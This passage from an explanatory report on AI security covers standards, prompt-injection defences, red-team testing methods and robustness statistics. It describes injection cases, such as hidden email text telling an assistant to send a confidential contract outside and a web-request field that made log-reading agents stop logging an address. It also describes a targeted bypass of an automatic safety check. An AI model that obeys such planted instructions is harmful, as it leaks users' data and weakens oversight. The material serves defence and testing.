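Flaw remediation (SI-02) fits machine learning least well. The control requires an organisation to identify, report and correct flaws, to test updates for effectiveness and side effects, and to install security updates within a period it sets. The company can follow these steps as usual for a bug in the library that loads the CV model.

If a tester instead finds a sentence that moves almost any applicant to the top of the list, there may be no update to install. The deadline in SI-02 runs from the release of an update, so without one the company is never late. The general duty to correct flaws still applies, but it has no deadline and no test for whether a partial correction is enough.

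The outline does not include SI-02 (flaw remediation) in its worked examples or further candidates. This seems a serious gap, because organisations need more help when a flaw has no patch. Least privilege and vulnerability scanning received AI guidance even though they, like SI-02, are in the moderate baseline, so the omission is hard to explain by NIST assuming that organisations already have the control.

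An overlay could fill much of this gap with fairly small changes. It could start the deadline on the day the company confirms the flaw and require the company to choose a mitigation before the deadline, such as sending the affected applications to a person. The company could repeat the original attack, along with variations, and compare the results with a limit set beforehand. That limit would fit under the outline's existing control on quality metrics (SA-15(01)). According to the outline's guidance on impact analysis (CM-04), a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behaviour, so the company should also rerun its other tests. How to repair the model itself is a separate problem.

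NIST seems willing to make larger changes elsewhere. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise SP 800-61, its guide to responding to security incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. An AI system can cause harm even if nobody has broken into it, so adding notes to the old procedure wouldn't be enough.

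### The UK code and ETSI EN 304 223

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. ETSI, the European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification later that year and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The standard is also voluntary.

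Both documents assign duties by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators put it into use, and data custodians control the data. For the email assistant, the model's supplier is a developer. The company is the system operator, and is also a developer to the extent that it builds the application. Each side of a contract can therefore see which requirements it has to meet.

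Developers must provide security patches where possible and tell system operators about them. They must also have plans for reducing the risk when they can't provide an update. A major update counts as a new version of the model, so the developer should test its security again. These provisions suit machine learning better than SI-02 because they allow for flaws that have no patch and for repairs that change other behaviour.

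Developers and system operators must publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities. The tester with the malicious invoice would know where to report the problem, both at the company and at its supplier. The SANS guidelines don't require such a policy.

The standard's phrase "where possible" still leaves much to the developer's judgement, and neither document sets a deadline for a mitigation or a way to measure whether it works, so two suppliers could treat the malicious invoice very differently and both claim to comply.

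### ISO/IEC 27090 and the management standards

ISO/IEC (2026) published the narrower ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026 to help organisations of any size understand, detect and mitigate threats specific to AI systems. It provides guidance rather than requirements, so companies can't be certified as meeting it.

According to *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary by the security firm IsecT, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on how the attack works, what damage it could do, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex relates the attacks to stages of a system's life and to the assets at risk. None of the main clauses is specifically about updates or disclosure, though the advice on individual threats may mention them.

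IsecT criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding accidents, design flaws and insiders. A security standard can reasonably focus on attacks, but largely disregarding insiders is a more serious weakness, because an employee with legitimate access to the training data could poison it more easily than a stranger could. IsecT also notes that the standard addresses threats to the owner of an AI system, not harm the system may do to other people.

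Two older standards cover how an organisation manages its work. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for information security management systems, and ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for AI management systems. ai-era.pages.dev's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an unsigned online guide, counts 38 AI controls in that standard and notes that the standard leaves technical security to ISO/IEC 27001. A certificate for either standard shows that an auditor has checked the organisation's management system, but not that its models resist any particular attack.

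### Companion guides and an AI controls matrix

The Center for Internet Security has also adapted its CIS Controls to AI, in three guides written with the security companies Astrix and Cequence, as Security MEA's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence Release New AI Security Companion Guides* reports. There is one guide each for large language models, agents, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. An organisation that already uses the CIS Controls can apply the guides without adopting a new framework.

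The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a separate matrix of AI controls in 18 domains. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for an independent audit at least once a year. It also relies on general standards, referring assessors to both ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001.

The matrix is more specific about remediation than NIST's outline. Its control A&A-06 requires a corrective action plan for audit findings, and the guidance says providers should name who is responsible and verify the results. For an AI system, this may mean running new attack tests, with evidence from before and after the repair. A model provider could follow this procedure for the malicious invoice if an auditor had reported it, but would still choose its own deadline and pass mark.

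### What participants criticised

Participants at the January workshop supported the Cyber AI Profile but asked for many changes. According to NIST, they wanted more examples involving agents, more use cases and more help with testing. Smaller organisations needed advice on implementation as well as strategy. Participants also wanted a workbook they could filter, because it is hard to find the relevant parts of such long tables.

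Participants asked NIST to avoid very specific guidelines, which could soon go out of date, but they also wanted concrete examples. NIST could satisfy both requests by keeping the outcomes general and publishing the examples separately, where it can revise them more often. The overlays might eventually provide these examples. Participants also left open who should be accountable for AI security.

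In the workshop session on overlays, NIST asked whether the moderate baseline captures the risks of AI systems. A single baseline may be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others, because the damage an AI system can do depends heavily on its tools and access rights. NIST intends to revisit its assumption of a moderate baseline and has asked for alternatives.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* summarises written comments from two industry groups that the Center runs. The Cybersecurity Coalition wanted more attention to updates and retraining, which can introduce new risks after deployment. The Hacking Policy Council asked NIST to distinguish security vulnerabilities from problems such as bias and false answers, since organisations confirm, fix and disclose them differently. It suggested that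 organisations may need a separate reporting process for each. The distinction is useful, although some of the Council's members work on testing AI systems and so have a commercial interest in the subject.

### Evidence on adoption

There is little evidence yet on how many organisations use these AI documents. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the Profile, which shows interest but not adoption. The announcement of the CIS guides gives no number of users. ISO/IEC 27090 is too new for a meaningful count.

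The general standards are much more widely used. US procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, require contractors to implement SP 800-53 controls, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. A finished overlay could therefore spread quickly if agencies wrote it into their contracts. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and claimants may come to use the Profile as a benchmark for reasonable security even if it doesn't become binding. Even if the controls were widely adopted, showing that they work would require comparing how often attacks succeed with and without them.

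## How AI systems are defended against attack

Researchers have compared many defences against prompt injection in this way. Developers can train the model to resist malicious instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, or design the system so that the model can do little harm even if an attack succeeds. These approaches differ greatly in how well they work and how much they reduce the system's usefulness.

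### One hostile email, step by step

Suppose a stranger emails an employee of the company in the example and hides an instruction below the signature, in white text on a white background. The instruction is to find the latest supplier contract and send it to an outside address. The employee can't see it, and she asks the assistant to summarise her new messages.

Such attacks have worked on real products. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a French article based on interviews with five security experts, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that became public in 2025.

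The attack starts when the application adds the attacker's email to the model's input. At this point, a filter can scan the email and block it if it looks malicious, and the application can remove hidden text. Neither measure is certain to work, because the attacker can phrase the instruction to the model in endless ways, including as an ordinary visible sentence.

The model then reads the email along with the system prompt and the employee's request, and may treat the hidden text as one more instruction. The supplier can train the model to ignore such text, and the application can label the email as untrusted. Both measures make the model less likely to obey the text, but they can't guarantee that it won't.

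A fooled model produces a tool call, a structured request for the application to run a function, such as sending a contract to a stranger. Before anything leaves the company, the application can refuse to send files to unknown addresses or ask an employee to confirm. This is the most dependable place to stop the attack because ordinary software can make the decision. But a rule covers only the actions its author thought of, and a hurried employee may confirm without reading. These checks also can't stop an attack that makes the model write a false summary, because that requires no tool call.

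Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point told Clubic about an attack on a company that used AI agents to read its security logs. Attackers wrote an instruction into a free-text field of a web request, telling the agents to stop logging a certain address for ten minutes, and the agents did so. A rule on outgoing email wouldn't have stopped this attack.

Google's Gemini assistant has controls at each of these points. According to Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, classifiers scan emails and web pages before the planning model reads them, and further checks help the model treat them as information rather than instructions. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which web addresses it can open, since an attacker can leak private data by hiding it in a link. Google says it needs these rules because no detector catches every injection.

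### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. If a web form asks for a surname, the programmer sends the command with a placeholder for it. The database works out the structure of the command before it inserts the surname, so whatever the visitor types, the command can only look for a customer with that name.

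This works because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from values. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out. The sentence "please send the contract to our new lawyer" could be content to report or an instruction to follow, and its wording doesn't settle which. The paper also cites measurements in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably taught models to keep the two apart.

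The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* on 8 December 2025. In it, David C, one of the agency's technical directors, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it can undermine the way developers protect their systems. A language model does not separate instructions from data. It only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

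He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix this problem in ordinary software, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

The comparison with SQL injection is still fair about the cause of the problem but misleading about how to fix it. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few sites had protected themselves, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches from AI applications.

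He recommends that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The assistant couldn't open the contract while handling the stranger's email, because the stranger couldn't open it either. Like splitting the assistant into parts, this would rule out some useful replies.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model on examples that contain injected instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. A company that rents the model then benefits without changing its own application.

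Some recent models resist attacks much better than earlier ones. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, describes attacks by professional testers in 129 simulated browser environments. Without other safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 31.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. The rate was 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5 but 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5, so a company can't assume that every recent model resists well. Anthropic also reported these results about its own products.

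A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading. In Anthropic's coding tests, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded at least once in 13 of them. A stranger who can send the assistant any number of emails has a similar advantage, although repeated attempts are easier to notice.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 found low failure rates for injections typed directly into a chat and higher rates for those that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The company's assistant is exposed to the second kind whenever it reads email.

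Success on public tests does not guarantee that a model will resist better attackers. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that a more capable automated attacker could reliably trick models previously considered robust.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it harder to attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They used two automated tools to collect attacks on a small model, then retrained one copy of the model on each collection. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks was more vulnerable to new attacks than the copy trained on 4,282. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for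 the other copy.

The sample is small, and the researchers had chosen tasks that simple attacks could already break. But training on the larger collection of attacks also produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers suspect that this collection mostly repeated a few tricks in different words. A supplier's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence of a good defence unless the attacks use different techniques.

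The researchers' own method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Without attacks, the retrained model completed 65% of its tasks, compared with 62% for the original. More persistent attackers still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

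### Filtering inputs and outputs

The SANS guidelines recommend filtering both the model's inputs and its outputs. An input filter is usually a classifier, a smaller model that labels text as safe or malicious. A company can add an input filter to a model it rents and replace the filter when a better one appears.

Many published filters have failed against attackers who adapt to them. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a filter called PIGuard blocked every attack in a fixed set but let through 28% of attacks tailored to the system it protected. A supplier's test against a fixed set can therefore make a filter look much safer than it is.

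Filters can also stop legitimate work. If a classifier flags an invoice because of one hidden sentence, the application may discard the whole invoice, and the assistant can't finish its task. In the Waterloo experiment, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks of one kind than the retrained model resisted. But the agent it protected completed only 16% of its users' tasks under that attack, according to Help Net Security. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the company can therefore succeed even when the filter blocks the attack.

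Output filters work better when the text to block is known in advance. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine defences meant to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Application code that checked the model's replies let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check would suit passwords and account numbers, but it is probably much less reliable when the model paraphrases a confidential contract.

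Combining filters can work very well because an attacker has to get past all of them. Anthropic's strongest setting checks incoming content for injections and uses a separate classifier to block dangerous tool calls. In the browser tests, this reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to 0.08%, and none succeeded against Opus 5. Both checks rely on models, so they can't guarantee protection. A company would also need to know how often they block harmless actions.

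Some filters work much better than others. In earlier browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its old safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

### Restricting the system by design

A design restriction doesn't depend on recognising an attack. One of the first major designs of this kind was CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program that runs code. The privileged model plans the work and never reads untrusted text. That text goes to the quarantined model, which has no tools.

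Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the mechanism in detail. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find Bob's address in this week's email and send him the contract. CaMeL would handle this as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program that fetches the emails, extracts Bob's address and sends the contract there.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the emails, including the stranger's.
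3. The quarantined model looks for Bob's address and returns it in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels the address and the contract with "capabilities", which record where each came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool call and its labels and then allows or refuses it.

The hidden instruction can't add a step, because the program already exists and the quarantined model can't change it. The stranger could still pass off their own address as Bob's, and a system with the two models but no labels might then send the stranger the contract. In CaMeL, the labels show that the address came from an outside email and that the stranger isn't among the contract's permitted readers, so a suitable policy blocks the call.

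This is close to a parameterised query. The system fixes its plan before any untrusted text arrives, and that text can only supply values. The software around the model separates instructions from data, so the defence doesn't rely on the model to distinguish them.

### What CaMeL costs in practice

Most tests of CaMeL use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which has 97 simulated tasks, such as managing email, using an online bank and booking travel, and 629 attack cases. Narisetty and colleagues report the published result that CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

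Later tests confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger loss of usefulness. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with the smaller GPT-4o mini. No attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 30% of ordinary tasks, compared with 64% without a defence. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own design completed 59.

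A weaker model probably writes worse plans, which may explain part of the gap from the published result. Both papers also propose rival designs, so their researchers had little incentive to make CaMeL perform well. But other designs have shown a similar drop in completed tasks. In *SPA* (2026), a system that also plans before it reads untrusted data stopped all 949 attacks, but turning on its data-flow checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%.

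Much of this loss of usefulness comes from strict policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks succeeded in one set of tests when CaMeL ran with its policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests reserving the strictest checks for actions that are irreversible or reach outside the company. The assistant could then arrange internal meetings under looser checks but would face stricter ones before emailing a contract. This approach seems sensible, though it needs testing, because each relaxed rule may give an attacker a way in.

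### What design restrictions miss

CaMeL prevents a stranger from giving the AI orders, but not from feeding it false information. If the employee asks for the amount due on an invoice, the AI may answer with a false figure from an email. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks of this type succeeded 49.1% of the time without CaMeL and 23.1% with it. The company would still need to check important facts against another source, such as its purchase records.

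CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. An employee may paste a stranger's text into the request, or tell the assistant to follow whatever instructions an email contains. The second case defeats the separation, because the employee has let the email determine the plan. Ma and colleagues found that, across the defences they tested, attacks succeeded much more often when the user didn't specify the action. A company can reduce this risk by training employees to name the action they want.

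CaMeL also does not check the text it shows to users. Tallam and Miller point out that a summary of the hostile email might repeat the stranger's instruction, and the employee might then forward the contract herself.

Each policy also applies to a single tool call, so it can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the assistant to eventually resolve every security incident it opens or pass it to a specialist. Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking the entire plan before any tool runs. The system can then reject an unsafe plan without spending time on its early steps, and prompt the planning model for a better one.

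Researchers have tested design restrictions less thoroughly than filters against attackers who adapt, but the early results are encouraging. In tests by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent, which checks each tool call against fixed privilege rules, reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. This evidence is limited because Narisetty and colleagues used one small model and one type of adapted attack, but Ma and colleagues also found that Progent remained effective against adaptive attacks.

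The best defence for the company's assistant depends on the task. Strict separation is worth its drawbacks when one request combines outside email with confidential documents. An assistant that only summarises public news has little to leak, so a well-trained model with filters may be enough.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example makes a model misjudge an input without giving it any instruction, so separating instructions from data doesn't help. The main defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, engineers search for the small change that most increases the model's error, then train the model on the changed picture with the correct label. They repeat the search as the model improves, because changes that fooled an earlier version may not fool the current one.

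Mathematically, ordinary training minimises the model's average loss L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the model weights, x for a picture and y for its correct label. Adversarial training replaces this loss with its highest value over all permitted changes δ:

max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the size of δ is at most ε

The engineers choose the limit ε. A larger limit covers more attacks but makes the task harder for the model.

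The search has to run repeatedly during training, which takes much more computing power. The model also usually becomes less accurate on unaltered pictures, because it must give the same answer for every permitted change and may stop using fine details that help it in normal use. For a medical scanner that attackers can't easily reach, this training could do more harm than good.

A robustness figure is the share of attacked inputs that a model still classifies correctly. It means little without the limit on how much an attacker may alter each input (ε), the attack used and the accuracy on unaltered inputs. Fixed tests made image recognition defences look stronger than they were, as they did with prompt injection filters. Ma and colleagues recount how researchers in 2018 broke many defences that had scored well against fixed attacks. A 2020 study broke 13 more, even though their developers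 had already tried testing them with attacks adapted to each defence.

A good robustness score applies only to the kind of change tested. A model that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a sticker on a stop sign. Designers can have the car check the model's reading against a map of known signs, so that one misread image doesn't determine what the car does.

### Protecting model weights from theft

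Model weights are files, so ordinary security measures carry over well to protecting them. The standard reference is a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. Each level corresponds to a more capable attacker:

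| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who try easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers don't publicly state which of these levels they meet. The speaker adds that some weights are still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though developers will probably come to keep them only in data centres. A company that rents a model can't inspect any of this, so it should ask its supplier for an independent assessment against a named level. The levels matter less for models whose weights anyone can download.

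Work on the highest security level is at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first revision of requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable states, including attackers with expertise years ahead of public research.

A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge needed to build a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five-level framework to this knowledge and identifies 44 ways to steal it. The knowledge is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can reveal an important idea in a short conversation even if the files are encrypted.

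## How AI systems are tested for security

To find out whether the defences around its assistant work together on its own documents and mail server, a company needs someone to attack the system. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* combines three strategies. Penetration testers try to break into the ordinary software, validation compares the model's answers with expected ones to detect tampering, and AI security tests, which are the security part of red teaming, simulate attacks on the model's behaviour.

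### Penetration testing and red teaming

A penetration test of an AI assistant that reads email would cover the login page, the document index and the code that opens PDF attachments. A tester who finds a vulnerability there can usually show exactly how to exploit it, and the same attack should fail every time once an engineer has patched it. A red-team test would send the assistant malicious emails and measure the rate at which it obeys them.

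The company needs both kinds of test, since an attacker who breaks into the document server can copy every contract without fooling the model.

Some controls around the model are best tested without the model. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends querying the document index directly with different employees' credentials. If a junior employee's login retrieves a salary record, the system fails the test, even if the model would have withheld the record. Testers can also send forbidden tool calls straight to the software that is supposed to block them. This software normally gives the same result for the same input, so a few tests can show much more than they would for a language model.

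OWASP also has a separate, voluntary AI Testing Guide, which it classes as an incubator project. Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, dates version 1.0 to November 2025. OWASP's file list for the guide contains 32 test cases: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. Some cover topics outside security, such as bias and invented facts, so a security team would need to select the relevant ones.

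### One test from permission to retest

A company may want to test whether a malicious invoice can make its AI assistant send a confidential contract to a stranger. Before the test starts, the system's owner should sign a document that lists the permitted targets, accounts, dates and methods, and names someone who can stop the test. The company can authorise attacks on its own mail server but not on its model supplier's computers, so it has to check the supplier's terms or ask for consent.

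The testers then list every route by which outside text reaches the model, including emails, attachments and retrieved documents. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attack techniques, groups them by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, which helps the testers break the invoice attack into steps. The stranger delivers the file, its hidden text injects an instruction, the assistant fetches the contract and the mail tool sends it out. The testers can look for a control at every step and use the ATLAS names in their report, so that other teams know which techniques they tried. ATLAS doesn't include a pass mark, and it doesn't show how often a technique would work against the company's own assistant.

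The OWASP AI Exchange suggests starting with known attacks from a public collection or a testing tool, then tailoring them to the system being tested. A generic instruction to reveal secrets is less convincing than a note on an invoice asking the assistant to attach the contract for reference. Testers should also reword and encode the attacks, and place some in documents that the system's search wouldn't rank first. Long conversations need separate tests because a model may refuse a request on the first turn but accept it by the tenth.

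A large set of attacks may still repeat a few techniques, as in the Waterloo experiment. According to Help Net Security, one attack tool in that experiment passed its variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Testers should therefore count techniques as well as messages.

In the test, each malicious invoice should arrive by the same route as a real one, with the filters on and the same model, system prompt and access rights as in production. The testers run each attack several times and check the result automatically. For the invoice, they could check whether the assistant opened the contract and then sent anything outside the company. The mail server's records are better evidence than the model's reply, which may be inaccurate.

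A security test's score has to combine how often attacks succeed with how much harm they cause. For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange considers how much the system can do on its own, whether the effects persist or spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse them. It also advises testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test set. A successful attack may be acceptable if an alert lets staff respond in time, but an alert that arrives ten minutes after a contract has left the company is too late.

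The testers should also send ordinary invoices, to check that the defences don't block legitimate work.

The testers' report should give the steps to reproduce each attack, the number of successes and attempts, and the exact configuration. It should also list what the testers left out, since the OWASP AI Exchange treats an untested route for documents as a finding. After the company makes changes, the testers repeat the original attacks, add new variations and run the ordinary tasks again. The company also has good reason to test again when the supplier changes the model, even if its own code hasn't changed.

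### Measuring robustness to altered inputs

Testers follow the same general steps for a model that classifies pictures or forecasts a number, but they search for adversarial examples. They first decide which alterations an attacker could really make to the input. If pictures come straight from a low-resolution camera, for instance, an attacker can't easily control individual pixels.

The OWASP AI Exchange illustrates the search for weaknesses with a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The testers assume that nobody can steal the model, so they don't use its weights. They send it altered pictures, observe its estimates and find no attack that is both feasible and harmful. The expected attacker is an expert with several days available, and a database of horse pictures with ages is available, so the testers also train their own copy of the model and search that for weaknesses.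 Some of the pictures that fool the copy also fool the original, and one would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails the test.

If the testers had assumed a less skilled attacker, they would have stopped earlier and passed the same system. Reports of robustness results should therefore state how much knowledge, time and access the testers assumed the attacker had.

### Why one pass proves little

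Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an email that fails today may succeed tomorrow. Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of success and no attempt affects another. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt at an attack has a 0.5% chance of success, a test that makes only one attempt will almost certainly find nothing. But an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and sending 200 emails costs very little.

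The same reasoning gives an upper bound for p when every attack in a test fails. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no success in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 failed attacks in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

If attacks on a system succeed at most 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 200 attempts could have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%, a company would need to run nearly 12,000 trials without a single successful attack.

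Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula, which assumes independence, overestimates the later rates at 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, probably because some scenarios were much harder than others and further attempts at those kept failing.

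It can also understate the danger, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure, which makes the next attempt more likely to work. The rule of three likewise covers only attacks like those in the test. Testing 300 rewordings of one trick is closer to running one trial than to running 300 independent ones.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes tests of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then devised a targeted attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

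Treating the firm's 720 runs as independent gives an upper bound of about 0.4%. If the ten repeats of each scenario add almost no information, the bound is closer to 4%. Both are far from Rehberger's result because the test set didn't include his attack. Heaton considers the original figure much narrower than a buyer might think, but not dishonest.

### The 2025 baseline

Public competitions partly solve this problem by paying many people to invent new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several large developers. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 scenarios. The models acted as agents with simulated tools, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. An automated judge assessed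 each attack, and people from the UK and US government institutes could review appeals.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every type of scenario. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and indirect ones in 36.8%. The high rate for indirect attacks is a concern for assistants that read strangers' email and can act on it.

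The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within ten to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, so an attacker could develop attacks on one product and use them against another. Larger and more capable models weren't consistently safer.

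A follow-up competition focused on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

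### Results from 2026

The attack collection from the 2025 competition soon became too easy for the best models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attacks on the model succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and nearly 0% even with 100. TechFeed reports that Anthropic has since replaced the collection with a newer one containing 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that the company's latest models have saturated common robustness tests.

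Some of this progress is real, but part of it may not extend to new attacks, because the organisers of the follow-up competition gave each developer the data on its own models, which let developers study the attacks. Gray Swan now repeats the competition regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

Claude Opus 5 did best on the newer collection in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI gave its newer GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection.

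Gray Swan published its own results for many models in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with Anthropic's models close behind, and that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also covers a public competition in November, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded.

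| Model and date | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July | 2.0% | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | 97.13% | Robustness to indirect injection; higher is better | Cross |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, November | 0.3% | Successes per attempt in the competition | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, November | 11.4% | Successes per attempt in the competition | Gray Swan |
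| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 2.3% | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, December | 94.3% | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | iAfrica |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The table lists two attack success rates for Nemotron, 11.4% and 94.3%. Much of the difference arises because the first rate counts single attempts and the second counts sets of 15, though the attacks also differed. Similarly, about 3.4% of attempts in the 2025 competition succeeded, but the overall success rate was 12.7% because the researchers divided by sessions rather than attempts.

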